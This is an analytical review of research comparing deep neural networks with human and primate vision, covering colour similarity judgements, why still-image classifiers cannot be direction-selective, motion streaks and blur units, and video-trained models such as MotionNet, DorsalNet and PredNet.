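In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) showed 100 participants two pairs of colours at a time and asked which pair was more alike. A ResNet trained on ImageNet matched the majority's choice in 56.5% of 200 comparisons and a vision transformer in 46.5%, neither significantly different from chance. A set of untrained wavelet filters, which measure patterns of several sizes in each colour channel, matched it in 71%.

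The choice of colours exaggerates this gap. Of the 200 pairs, the researchers picked 140 because the ResNet and the wavelet filters gave very different results for them. In comparisons that included at least one of the other 60 pairs, the ResNet matched people's judgements 71% of the time and the filters 77%. In comparisons that used only the 140 pairs, the figures were 41% and 67%. The ResNet's results clearly differ from people's judgements in some cases, but the overall score doesn't show how common these cases are among ordinary colours.

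Newer comparisons disagree about which kind of training helps. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours and found that only CLIP models matched the judgements in fine detail. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, got the best results from masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures. They compared networks with a model of human colour naming, based on a survey of 2,496 people, that lets a colour belong partly to several of 86 categories.

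Igali and Shamoi also removed the agreement that ordinary colour distance could explain. They used a partial correlation:

r = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between the network and the naming model, b is the correlation between the network and a standard measure of perceived colour distance, and c is the correlation between the naming model and that distance. If a is 0.6, b is 0.7 and c is 0.6, the partial correlation is only about 0.3. Masked autoencoders had partial correlations of up to 0.47, and the best of the other nine networks had one of 0.28.

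This control is better than none, but it accounts for perceived distance and not for distance in pixel values. The naming model calculates its categories from red, green and blue values, and a masked autoencoder has to reproduce those values. Some of the remaining agreement could therefore arise because both models depend on these values.

Ehab and colleagues studied much smaller colour differences, which people can only just see. For each of 18 central colours, they sampled 250 nearby colours that people can't distinguish from it and 250 that people can. For about 50 networks, they selected the 250 samples that produced activity closest to that for the central colour, and measured their overlap with the indistinguishable set as intersection over union. The best score was about 0.22, which they interpret as weak agreement with human thresholds. VGG-16 did about as well as much larger, newer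 networks.

However, if the method worked as described, a score of 0.22 is below chance. A random choice of 250 samples would include about 125 of the indistinguishable ones, giving 125/375, or 0.33. To score 0.22, the networks would have to systematically rate visibly different colours as more similar than indistinguishable ones, which is hard to believe. The calculation may have differed from the published description, and until that is clear, the low scores are poor evidence about the networks.

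### Exchanging red and blue

Even if a network matched human similarity judgements perfectly, it wouldn't follow that a unit's place in this arrangement makes it a unit for red. A thought experiment shows why.

Swapping the red and blue values in every image, along with the red and blue weights of every first-layer filter, does not change a trained network's responses. For example, a filter with weights of (1, −0.2, −0.2) responds to a reddish pixel of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) with 0.8 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.72. After the swap, the weights are (−0.2, −0.2, 1), the pixel is (0.2, 0.2, 0.8), and the response is still 0.72. Because the first-layer responses stay the same, so do all later responses, the similarities between patterns of activity, and the class scores.

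The two networks would also stay equivalent during training if the second started with the exchanged first-layer weights and saw the exchanged images in the same order. Each training step would change both networks in the same way, apart from the exchange, so someone who could examine only the later layers couldn't tell them apart. But a unit that responds to red pixels in the original network responds to blue pixels in the second, so we can't determine which hue a unit stands for from its relations to other units.

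Class names don't show whether the unit responds to red or blue things. It might raise the score for "strawberry" in both networks, because the strawberries in the exchanged photographs have blue pixel values. Those values are also ambiguous, since the order of the channels is only a convention. The network would be the same whether the camera stored its blue measurement first or someone dyed the strawberries blue and kept the usual order. In the first case the strawberries are still red, so the unit still responds to red things, while in the second it responds to blue things.

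The hue a unit represents is determined by the network's connection to the world, meaning which wavelengths of light drive each input channel and which surfaces the unit's activity varies with during training and use. The experiment with random hue shifts shows how much training depends on this connection being stable. When any object could have any hue, the network did not learn an orderly representation of hue.

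In similarity studies, the researcher normally supplies this connection by showing the same colours to the people and the network. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi also used a method that, as Igali and Shamoi note, is unsupervised. It aligns the two sets of similarities without information about which colours correspond. This can work because colour space is asymmetric, with some regions more crowded than others. But if the original network matched people perfectly, the method would pair its twin's response to blue with the human response to red.

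The exchange resembles the inverted spectrum, an old philosophical puzzle about two people who use colour words identically, although red things look to one the way green things look to the other. Their difference lies in experience, and no test of behaviour reveals it. Researchers can easily measure the difference between the two networks by showing them coloured lights, but this does not settle whether anything looks red to either network.

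### Good predictions from different mechanisms

A network and a person can also agree about colours for different reasons. Bowers and colleagues make this objection about vision in general in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*). They argue that the main evidence for networks as models of human vision comes from predicting brain activity or behaviour across large sets of images, without varying one property at a time. Shape and texture usually occur together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture may predict the responses of a person who relies on shape. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that test specific hypotheses, and argue that networks fail to reproduce many findings from such experiments.

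Pixel distance, a short formula, agrees with human colour categories as often as an ImageNet ResNet-50 with dozens of layers. Networks also tend to make mistakes on different images than people do. Flachot acknowledges this but still argues that the similarities in colour vision outweigh the differences.

In a published reply, Golan and colleagues argue that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a network's failure counts against its particular design or training, and researchers can try another network. The colour results fit this view well, since changing the task raised agreement with human categories from 16% to 82%. But the view also makes the general approach difficult to refute, so the evidence has to concern particular networks.

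DiCarlo and colleagues reply that a scientific account of vision needs models that take actual images as input, and a common system for evaluating those models. Verbal theories often make no prediction for a new photograph, so it is reasonable to value models that do. But a common system can include controlled experiments as well as large collections of photographs, and the objection is strongest against evaluations that leave out the experiments.

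Such experiments are easy to run for colour and can reveal differences that overall scores do not show. In the normal rendered room, DeepCC and ResNet-50 both had a median constancy index of 1. When Flachot and colleagues removed the six coloured patches from the wall, DeepCC's median accuracy halved to 40%, while ResNet-50's stayed at 100%. Earlier experiments had found that adding coloured samples to a scene can improve human constancy, so DeepCC, although less accurate, is more like humans than ResNet-50 in its use of these cues.

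## What a classifier of still images can register about motion

A still image can contain things that usually accompany movement, such as a smeared background or a runner's raised knee. A unit that responds to one of these is easy to mistake for a motion unit.

### One frame at a time

Suppose a researcher feeds the frames of a film, x₁ to x_T, to InceptionV1 one by one. No unit can be direction-selective for the movement, for the following reasons:

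1. A feed-forward classifier keeps no memory between images, so a unit's response to frame t is f(xₜ), whatever came before.
2. The film therefore produces the responses f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_T).
3. The reversed film contains the same frames, so it produces the same responses in reverse order.
4. The total, the average and the peak are the same in both cases, so the unit doesn't respond more to the movement than to its reverse.

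For example, a film of a bar crossing a unit's receptive field from left to right might produce responses of 0, 2, 5, 3 and 0. The reversed film gives 0, 3, 5, 2 and 0, and both sets of responses add up to 10. A common index of direction selectivity divides the difference between the two totals by their sum, which here gives 0. A cell that responded to only one of the two directions would score 1.

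This holds for every unit in the network, whatever its depth and whatever images the network was trained on. The order of the responses differs between the two films, so a system that compared responses over time could recover the direction of motion, as networks that take several frames as input can.

Comparing the wrong films can still make a unit look selective for direction of motion. *Zoom In* describes InceptionV1 units for dogs' heads that face left and others for heads that face right. A film of a dog walking to the right would activate the right-facing unit more than a mirror image of the film would, because the mirror image also turns the head to face left. The proper control is the original film played backwards, in which the dog moves left while still facing right and the unit's total response is unchanged.

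### Blur gives an axis but not a direction

A camera collects light for as long as its shutter is open, so a photograph of something moving is roughly an average of many brief frames:

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

A still image records the average light at each pixel during the exposure, and that average doesn't depend on the order in which the light arrived. If a bright dot crosses ten pixels at constant speed, each pixel receives a tenth of the light, whichever end the dot started from. An uneven streak doesn't reveal the direction of motion either. A dot that slows down as it moves right leaves more light at the right-hand end, but so does a dot that starts there and speeds up as it moves left.

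*Learning to Extract a Video Sequence from a Single Motion-Blurred Image* (2018) describes a problem for software that tries to turn a blurred photograph into a short film. Each object could have moved either forward or backward, so a picture with three moving objects has eight valid combinations of directions. The length of a streak doesn't determine the speed either without the exposure time. A ten-pixel streak could come from a dot moving at 1,000 pixels per second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, or at 100 pixels per second during a tenth.

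More recent methods resolve the ambiguity by using additional pictures. *Image as an IMU* (2025) estimates a camera's velocity from the blur in one video frame, but the true velocity could equally well point the opposite way. To choose a direction, the method shifts the frame's contents both ways and checks which result better matches the neighbouring frames. *Moment-Reenacting* (2026) also describes the loss of temporal order as a central difficulty, and mentions an earlier method that relies on three consecutive blurred pictures.

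Pictures from many phone cameras are a partial exception, because the camera records the rows one after another. An upright pole that moves sideways therefore comes out slanted, and the slant depends on the direction of movement. But a pole that really leans can produce the same picture.

Streaks are still useful to animals. *Direct evidence for encoding of motion streaks in human visual cortex* explains that a streak's orientation carries information about a moving object's path. As speed increases, cells in macaque V1 respond more strongly to orientations parallel to their preferred direction of movement. Simulations in *Early visual signatures and benefits of intra-saccadic motion streaks* suggest why. When a small target moved at 10 degrees of the visual field per second, filters parallel and perpendicular to its path responded about equally. At 100 degrees per second, the parallel filters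 still gave a brief burst because the target stayed within one stripe of the filter. The perpendicular filters gave almost no response because the target crossed their opposing stripes too quickly.

A line unit in a classifier would also respond to a horizontal streak in a photograph, since the streak is a line, but it would respond just as well to a twig. The classifier lacks the other signals that the V1 cells have for distinguishing the two directions along the line.

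### Units that prefer blur

Some units respond to blur itself. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, looked for them in AlexNet. They modelled their images on those from an earlier study of macaque V4, which had found cells that preferred blurred shapes to sharp ones. They rotated 51 simple bright shapes to make 362 versions, then applied seven levels of Gaussian blur to each, with standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. This gave 2,534 images.

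For each unit, Entezari and Bair found the level of blur that produced the single strongest response. Of the 256 units in the second layer, 62% responded most strongly to a sharp shape, 10% at the maximum blur and 28% somewhere in between. Many of the units with intermediate peaks had no obvious connection with blur, so the researchers applied two further criteria to them:

- The lax criterion requires the unit's average response to all 362 shapes to be higher at the peak level than at either extreme.
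- The strict criterion requires that average to be higher than even the strongest single response at either extreme.

With shapes 31 pixels across, 28 units in the second layer (11%) met the lax criterion, and seven of these (2.7% of the layer) met the strict one. In the third layer, 11% of units met the strict criterion, as did 9% in the fourth. With larger shapes, 36 of the 1,000 class units in the final layer met the strict criterion, including those for Shetland sheepdogs and Granny Smith apples.

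Entezari and Bair then searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that activated these units most strongly. Five of the seven strict units in the second layer responded to out-of-focus regions, and another often preferred gradual shading, like that on a rounded surface. The last responded to a boundary between fine texture and a blurred or blank area, much like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The shape test is poor at finding boundary units because blurring a shape excites one part of the receptive field and suppresses another. After inspecting all 256 units by eye, the researchers judged that 36 responded mainly to such boundaries.

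A unit that responds to blur is not necessarily a motion unit. Gaussian blur spreads light equally in all directions, whereas movement spreads it along one axis. A horizontal smear ten pixels long turns a vertical edge into a gradual ramp but leaves a long horizontal edge sharp, and none of the 2,534 images had this pattern. Blur also has causes other than movement, and in the photographs the units' preferences mostly reflected focus, shading, fur and glare. Units that respond to focus would be useful to a classifier because birds and insects in its training photographs often appear sharp against a blurred background.

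A better test would compare a unit's responses to photographs smeared along one axis, at several angles, with its responses to equally blurred, out-of-focus versions. A unit that responded only to the horizontal smear would at least be tuned to an axis, but the experimenter would still have to rule out a response to the horizontal lines that the smear creates.

### Posture and context

Even a sharp photograph can suggest movement, an effect psychologists call implied motion. The direction of a sprinter in mid-stride is obvious, for example, because people rarely run backwards.

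Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2008), in *A Motion Aftereffect From Still Photographs Depicting Motion*, tested whether such pictures engage direction-selective cells in people. After someone watches movement in one direction for a while, a still pattern seems to drift the opposite way, probably because cells tuned to the first direction have become less active. Participants viewed a series of photographs of people, animals and vehicles that all seemed to be heading the same way, either left or right. They then judged the direction of a cloud of dots, only some of which moved together.

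After leftward photographs, the dots had to contain more real leftward movement to look balanced. The balance point, measured as a percentage of dots, differed by 8.7 points between the leftward and rightward conditions. Both conditions used the same 103 photographs, mirror-reversed as needed, so their content can't explain the result. In a second experiment, a three-second pause reduced the difference from 8.9 points to 2.3. A real aftereffect should fade like this, while a deliberate bias in people's answers probably wouldn't.

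It is less clear that implied motion itself activates MT. *Interactions between motion and form processing in the human visual system* reviews brain-imaging studies in which pictures that implied motion produced more activity in MT than pictures that didn't. But a running figure also has different edges from a standing one. In *Implied motion activation in cortical area MT*, Lorteije, Barraclough and colleagues recorded from individual cells in macaques and scanned people, and concluded that low-level visual features can explain the activation.

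People learn how appearance relates to movement by watching things move for years, and networks can learn the same associations from video. *Im2Flow* (2017) trains a network on unlabelled videos to predict how each part of a still picture is moving. An ImageNet classifier learns only from still photographs. It might develop a unit for running postures if that helped it to separate classes, but nothing in its training connects the posture with movement. If every scene in those photographs had been running backwards in time, then apart from any slant added by the camera, the photographs would be identical, and so would the trained network.

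Posture and context are unreliable guides to motion. Yeung, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reanimating Images using Neural Representations of Dynamic Stimuli*, give the example of an eagle that could be either flapping or gliding. In another clip, a space shuttle climbs to the right, but the camera follows it, so the exhaust moves down and to the left in the picture. The researchers compared a video generator that received only the first frame of each clip with a network that also received the viewer's brain activity. The generator's average error was 1.19, even counting only the best of its ten attempts. The network with brain data had an error between 0.54 and 0.63.

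There seems to be no published test of whether units in an image classifier respond to implied motion. Such a test would need at least four kinds of photograph: figures running to the left, running to the right, standing facing left and standing facing right. A unit that responds to every right-facing figure, running or standing, is sensitive to the direction the figure faces. A unit that responds only to right-facing runners is a stronger candidate for responding to implied motion, but it may just detect a particular arrangement of limbs. If it also responded to galloping horses and speeding cars, but not to standing horses and parked cars, its responses would be harder to explain by posture alone.

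### Predicting activity in MT

Researchers have also used image-trained networks to predict brain activity in people watching films. In *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features*, a ResNet built for image recognition processed the film frames, and a linear model predicted brain scans from its responses. The predicted and real scans had average correlations of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.37 for three people, and the predictions were significant throughout the visual cortex.

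A network without any motion signal can predict some of the activity in motion areas, partly because that activity also reflects what is in a single frame. In *STSBench*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded from 2,244 neurons, mostly in MT and the neighbouring area MST, while two macaques watched 200-millisecond clips. From this activity, the researchers could roughly reconstruct the first frame of a clip, including the outlines of shelves and tables but not fine detail. Some things also tend to move more than others, so a network that recognises people may predict part of the activity that their movement causes.

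Static content is only part of the explanation, however. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) summarises a 2011 study by Nishimoto and Gallant, in which most MT neurons represented motion in a way that avoids responding to static stimuli. In Yeung and colleagues' comparison, the best video network also predicted brain activity better than the best image network, with correlations of 0.285 to 0.324 in three people, compared with 0.219 to 0.272. But these figures are not specific to MT, and the networks differ in design and training data as well as in their access to information over time. Trepka and colleagues' main results are specific to motion areas, but they concern models that process several frames together, so they don't show how well an image classifier would perform.

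Processing frames one at a time does limit what an image network can predict about motion. Suppose an MT cell fires 40 times per second during a clip and 10 times per second when the clip runs backwards. Averaging the network's responses over the clip ignores the order of the frames, so the prediction must be the same for both versions. The best single prediction is 25, which is wrong by 15 each time. Testing only on films without reversed versions could miss this failure completely.

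### Streaks generated for a model of MT

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, generated still images to produce high predicted activity in MT. In their model, V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video, turns 64 frames into features. TRIBE v2, trained on brain scans of people watching films, uses these features to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain.

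Bladon and Bent optimised a grey image for 3,000 steps, repeating it to make a motionless film. They maximised

A_target − A_rest − 0.001 ‖S‖²

A_target is the average predicted activity in the chosen region, A_rest is the average everywhere else, and S is the image's Fourier spectrum. The second term penalises images that activate the whole brain, and the third penalises excessive fine detail.

All five runs for MT produced sharp radial or diagonal streaks, like those in a long-exposure photograph. The highest predicted activity was 0.49, compared with an average of −0.21 for random noise. Zero is average activity, and the units are roughly standard deviations.

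This is not evidence about image classifiers, because V-JEPA 2 learned from video and TRIBE v2 learned which V-JEPA 2 features correlate with MT activity when people watch films. Either model could have linked streaks with movement, which AlexNet and InceptionV1 could not learn to do from still images.

Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 learned features for signs of movement that appear even in a single frame, and that TRIBE v2 uses these to predict MT activity. This is plausible, since fast movement often leaves streaks in the frames of a film. Real movement can't explain the result, because the repeated image contains none. Networks built to measure motion mostly report little or none for a repeated still, even for the Rotating Snakes illusion, which people see turning, as Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like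 humans?*

A simpler explanation is that the model predicts higher MT activity for any oriented lines. Bladon and Bent also generated images for other brain regions, and the MT activity predicted for those images is some evidence against this explanation.

| Image | Appearance | Predicted MT activity |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for MT | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.49 |
| Generated for a face-selective region | Parts of faces | 0.19 |
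| Generated for V4 | Medium-sized curves | −0.02 |
| Random noise | No structure | −0.21 |
| Generated for a scene-selective region | Parallel straight lines | −0.30 |
| Generated for V1 | Small oriented edges | −0.45 |

Small edges and parallel lines lowered predicted MT activity below the level for noise, so orientation alone isn't enough to raise it. The penalty on other regions probably didn't cause this drop directly, because MT accounts for only 38 of the roughly 20,000 points. The streaks may differ from the other patterns in length, thickness, contrast and the way they converge, and any of these could matter. Faces increased predicted MT activity without any streaks, perhaps because faces in films are usually moving. The model may therefore respond to whatever tends to accompany movement.

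The figure of 0.49 for MT is also hard to interpret because Bladon and Bent report no comparison with photographs. For the face-selective region, the generated image reached 0.34 and a photograph of a face only 0.08, so optimisation can produce much stronger responses than an ordinary picture does.

Several controls would help to distinguish implied motion from a preference for certain lines:

- Show the model wood grain, hanging wires and combed hair, matched to the streaks in orientation, thickness and contrast. If these work as well as the streaks, a preference for lines is enough to explain the result.
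- Compare sharp photographs of runners and falling cups with photographs of standing people and cups at rest, matching their edges as closely as possible. A consistent difference would suggest implied motion, because these pictures contain no streaks.
- Smear a photograph along one axis and compare it with an equally blurred, out-of-focus version.
- Show the model moving dots, and check whether the points in MT that respond most to horizontal streaks also respond most to horizontal movement. Bladon and Bent themselves propose optimising images that change over time, since their method can't separate a response to real motion from a response to implied motion.
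- Replace V-JEPA 2 with an image classifier, fit the model to the same brain scans and generate the images again. If streaks still appeared, training on video would not be necessary to produce them. The link between streaks and movement would then have to come from the scans, because the classifier had no way to learn it.

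## Motion units in networks trained on moving images

An image classifier that processes a film frame by frame produces the same total response when the film runs backwards. A network that receives several frames at once can compare them, so its units can become direction-selective. Whether they do depends on the network's design, its task and its training clips.

### The smallest direction detector

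Detecting direction requires a comparison between at least two positions at two moments. Let A and B be the brightness at two neighbouring points, with B to the right of A, and let 1 and 2 stand for the first and second frames. The detector computes

A₁ × B₂ − B₁ × A₂

In the table, brightness is the difference from a grey background, so the background is 0 and a bright spot is 1.

| Input | A₁ | B₁ | A₂ | B₂ | Output |
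|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot moves right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 |
| Spot moves left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 |
| Spot stays at A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 − 0 × 1 = 0 |

Any other still picture also gives 0, because A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂ make the two products equal. Swapping the frames reverses the sign, as it should for a response to direction.

This detector does not respond to a spot that jumps past B in one step. Doubling the contrast quadruples its output, so a strong response could mean either high contrast or a speed the detector is tuned to. A useful system needs many detectors with different spacings and some correction for contrast.

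Convolutional filters add their inputs instead of multiplying them, but rectification allows a similar comparison. Take a filter that spans two frames, with weights of 1 for A₁ and B₂ and a bias of −1. If each brightness is 0 or 1, the filter responds only when both are 1, so its output equals A₁ × B₂. For brightness values between 0 and 1, the output approximates this product. A second filter can do the same for B₁ and A₂, and the next layer can subtract one response from the other. Training can find such weights by the same small adjustments that produce colour filters, if detecting direction helps with the task.

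### MotionNet

In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a small network called MotionNet to classify velocity. They made clips of six frames, each 32 × 32 pixels, by sliding greyscale photographs past a window. Each photograph moved in one of eight directions at one of eight speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame, which gave 64 classes. The first layer had 128 filters, each covering 6 × 6 pixels and all six frames. Rideaux and Welchman compared this layer with V1 and the 64 output units with MT.

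MotionNet classified about 80% of new clips correctly, compared with 1.6% by guessing. It reached about 50% on clips from a realistic film of a drive through a city and 100% on drifting gratings.

The class labels determined the output units' preferred velocities, so those preferences are not a discovery. The first layer is more informative because its filters started as random noise and became patterns of drifting stripes, much like the receptive fields of V1 cells.

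Plaids, which consist of two overlapping gratings moving in different directions, allow a better comparison. People usually see a plaid as a single pattern moving in a third direction. V1 cells respond to the motion of the component gratings, while some MT cells respond to the motion of the whole pattern. MotionNet's two layers were divided in the same way, but its output units were all pattern-selective, whereas MT contains both component-selective and pattern-selective cells.

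The labels probably caused this difference. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2021) added a layer between the filters and the output and trained the new network to estimate horizontal and vertical velocity as continuous numbers. The labels no longer fixed what each unit in the "MT" layer preferred, and the layer developed both component- and pattern-selective units. The component units were more sharply tuned for single gratings and the pattern units for plaids, so a mixture may give better estimates across simple and complex images.

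### Biases that come from photographs

More V1 cells prefer horizontal or vertical movement than diagonal movement. MotionNet developed the same bias even though all eight directions were equally common in its training clips, so gravity and walking over level ground may not be needed to explain the bias in V1.

To find the cause of the bias, Rideaux and Welchman changed the training images. Rotating the photographs by 45 degrees produced a preference for diagonal movement. Replacing them with round dots removed the bias, and stretching the dots brought it back. The bias came from the orientation of edges in the still photographs, since the task and the directions of movement stayed the same throughout.

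MotionNet also reproduced an illusion in which low-contrast gratings seem to move more slowly. The illusion arose because slow clips of natural images vary less in brightness across pixels and frames. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be alike, so a small shift changes little. The network therefore learned to associate low contrast with slow movement, and its slow-tuned units had higher bias constants. The usual explanation of the illusion is that people expect most things to be still or slow, and rely more on this expectation when the image is unclear. That explanation does not fit MotionNet, because slow speeds were no more common than fast ones in its training.

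If a fast grating of contrast c produces a response of c in a fast-tuned unit and 0.8c + 0.1 in a slow-tuned one, the fast-tuned unit responds more strongly at full contrast (1 versus 0.9). At a contrast of 0.25, the slow-tuned unit responds more strongly (0.3 versus 0.25), although the speed hasn't changed.

When the researchers trained a new network on clips altered so that slow ones had higher contrast, it gave higher speed estimates for low-contrast gratings. A network trained on more fast clips than slow ones, with contrast unchanged, still gave lower speed estimates for low-contrast gratings.

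The researchers then tested eight people with a grating whose speed fluctuated around a constant average. The fluctuations made judgements more uncertain than lowering the contrast did, so if people generally expect slow movement, the grating should have looked slower. They found no significant slowing. Eight people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the low-contrast grating did look significantly slower than the fluctuating one.

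MotionNet also led to a successful prediction about MT. Its fast-tuned output units had sharper direction tuning than its slow-tuned ones, and existing recordings from 48 macaque MT cells showed the same relationship (a correlation of −0.45 between preferred speed and tuning width). At low speeds, a photograph moving right produces nearly the same frames as one moving right and slightly upwards, so a slow-tuned unit can't easily separate the two directions. The artificial clips contained no motion streaks, so streaks aren't necessary for this effect.

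### Reverse-phi

If a pattern changes from light to dark as it moves, people tend to see it move the opposite way. Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017) explain in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly* that this illusion, called reverse-phi, occurs in species from humans to invertebrates. They traced it in fruit flies to motion-detecting cells sensitive to certain combinations of brightening and darkening.

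In the two-point detector, a bright spot at A that becomes an equally dark spot at B gives A₁ = 1 and B₂ = −1. The direction flips because the output is 1 × −1 − 0 × 0 = −1, the same as for a bright spot moving left.

The 2021 network had never received clips with reversed contrast (reverse-phi), yet its units' preferred directions reversed for these clips in both layers, as they do in macaque V1 and MT. Rideaux and Welchman also found that the network overestimated the speed of slow reverse-phi movement and underestimated that of fast movement. The difference in activity between units tuned to opposite directions grows with speed for ordinary movement but shrinks for reverse-phi. Some unpublished observations suggest that people make these speed errors too.

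The speed estimates need some caution because the test contained only two frames of moving dots, followed by blank frames, while the network was trained on six frames of continuous movement. The network underestimated the speed of even ordinary movement in this test. The reversal of direction is more convincing because the researchers compared it with ordinary movement shown in the same two-frame format.

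### Probing an optical-flow network

Optical flow is a map of how far and in which direction each part of an image moves between frames. The network FlowNetS estimates it from two consecutive frames. In *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?*, De Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020) trained a slightly modified version of FlowNetS on about 22,000 pairs of images in which computer-generated chairs moved across photographs. They examined its units with methods physiologists use on animals.

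The researchers rejected feature visualisation because two of its usual remedies for noise are unsuitable for motion: penalising fine detail can remove patterns that are useful for estimating flow, and randomly shifting or rotating the images changes the flow itself. Instead, they presented drifting gratings and fitted a Gabor function (a wave inside a bell-shaped window) to each unit's responses.

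In the deepest encoding layer, 592 of the 1,024 units responded to the gratings, and the Gabor function described most of them well. The median range of spatial frequencies to which a unit responded was 1.36 octaves, close to the 1.4 reported for macaque visual cortex. The median orientation bandwidth was 52 degrees, compared with 65 in macaques.

Other results depend on the training images or the network's design, and it isn't always clear which. Many units preferred gratings whose half-wavelength was about 200 pixels. The chairs in the training images averaged 200 pixels in size, and half the width of the units' receptive fields was 192 pixels, so either could explain this preference. Training the network on smaller chairs would help separate the two explanations.

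The two-frame input is a clearer limitation. Units responded to a broad range of temporal frequencies, with a median width of 0.27 cycles per frame, and de Jong and colleagues calculate that using more frames could narrow this range. The preferred frequencies were also skewed towards 0.5 cycles per frame. At exactly that frequency, the grating shifts by half a cycle between frames, so rightward and leftward movement produce identical pairs of images. A peak close to this frequency is therefore poor evidence of direction selectivity.

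About 15% of the active units responded more strongly to expanding or contracting patterns than to drifting gratings, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotation. The rotation figure may be inflated, because the outer parts of the rotating patterns moved very fast.

The researchers also tested whether a wider receptive field helps with the aperture problem. They trained three versions of the network with receptive fields 191, 255 and 383 pixels wide at the first flow estimate. Versions with wider receptive fields correctly estimated the movement of larger bars. All three had the same training, so this ability depended on the architecture.

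### DorsalNet and self-motion

MT belongs to the dorsal visual pathway, which processes movement and continues to areas such as MST. Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021), in *Your head is there to move you around*, proposed that this pathway's properties come from the need to track one's own movement. They trained DorsalNet, a network whose filters span space and time, on ten-frame clips from a camera moving through simulated environments. The network had to estimate quantities such as the camera's heading, speed and rotation.

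DorsalNet's responses predicted recordings from single cells in the dorsal pathway well, but those of networks trained to recognise actions in videos did not, even though their training clips contained a lot of movement. Mineault and colleagues also generated preferred stimuli for DorsalNet's units and described its features as similar to those of V1, MT and MST. *Truly pattern* later found that DorsalNet's units behaved much like component and pattern cells in rat visual cortex.

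DorsalNet's advantage over MotionNet is less certain because it depends on how the networks are fitted to the recordings. With one method, the normalised correlation for MST cells was 0.47 for DorsalNet and 0.36 for MotionNet. With another, the figures were 0.45 and 0.44, a difference well within the error. MotionNet, a small network trained on sliding photographs, can therefore predict these cells almost as well with some fitting methods.

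Later work also casts doubt on whether a network has to learn self-motion from labels. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* reports that an unsupervised network predicted the same kind of data better. Accurate self-motion estimates also evidently don't guarantee brain-like units. In *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, convolutional networks trained for accuracy matched cells in the dorsal part of MST less well than non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each input as a sum of non-negative parts.

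It is also unclear how well these results extend to ordinary vision. *A deep learning model of self-motion using gaze-centered image sequences* points out that when people walk with their gaze on one spot, their eyes rotate to keep its image steady. This rotation changes the pattern of motion on the retina. Trepka and colleagues note that comparatively few studies of the dorsal pathway have used natural images. Their 2026 dataset of responses to video should help fill this gap.

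DorsalNet also misses one kind of motion. Zhu, Serre and Warren (2024), in the conference abstract *Do CNNs Trained on Self-Motion Videos Develop Sensitivity…*, distinguish first-order motion, such as the movement of light and dark texture, from third-order motion, which requires tracking features such as an object's boundary. They tested DorsalNet on virtual crowds in which each object's texture moved either with its boundaries or against them.

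When people follow such a crowd, their walking direction depends mostly on the boundaries. Blurring the boundaries makes people rely more on the texture, which increases the difference between the two conditions. Blurring had no such effect on DorsalNet. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network detects first-order motion but doesn't track features. A unit can therefore be direction-selective and predict some cells' responses well without responding to the motion that most influences a person in the same scene.

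### Rotating Snakes in a prediction network

Rotating Snakes is a still picture of rings made from repeating white, yellow, black and blue elements. Most people see the rings turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) reported in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* that a network called PredNet predicts this rotation.

PredNet learns to predict the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on the errors. Watanabe and colleagues trained it on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the picture, had it generate the next frames, and used a separate program to measure movement between those frames.

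The predicted rings turned in the direction that people see. A control picture with the same shapes and colours in a different arrangement produced no rotation, and it looks still to people too. The network could predict the movement of a real propeller after about 40,000 training frames, but the illusion appeared only after about 400,000. The two-point detector would give 0 for a repeated picture, but PredNet has a memory, so its internal state can change even when its input doesn't.

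In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) reproduced the illusory motion effect in a trained network supplied by Watanabe's group. They then trained ten new copies on the same videos, starting from different random weights.

| Picture | What people see | Ten retrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Snakes in colour | Counter-clockwise rotation | Four counter-clockwise, one clockwise, five weak or non-rotational |
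| Rotating Snakes in grey | The same rotation | No rotation in any copy |
| Control picture | No rotation | No rotation in any copy |
| A related illusion with colour gradients | Clockwise rotation | Four clockwise, four counter-clockwise |

People vary in how they see these illusions, so variation between copies alone isn't a decisive objection. In a 1979 study of an earlier illusion of this type, 41% of participants saw no movement, movement in the less common direction, or movement that changed direction. The grey picture is a more serious problem because it produces the illusion in people but didn't in any of the copies, or in ten further copies trained on grey videos. PredNet's initial success therefore gives little support to the claim that predictive coding causes the illusion in people.

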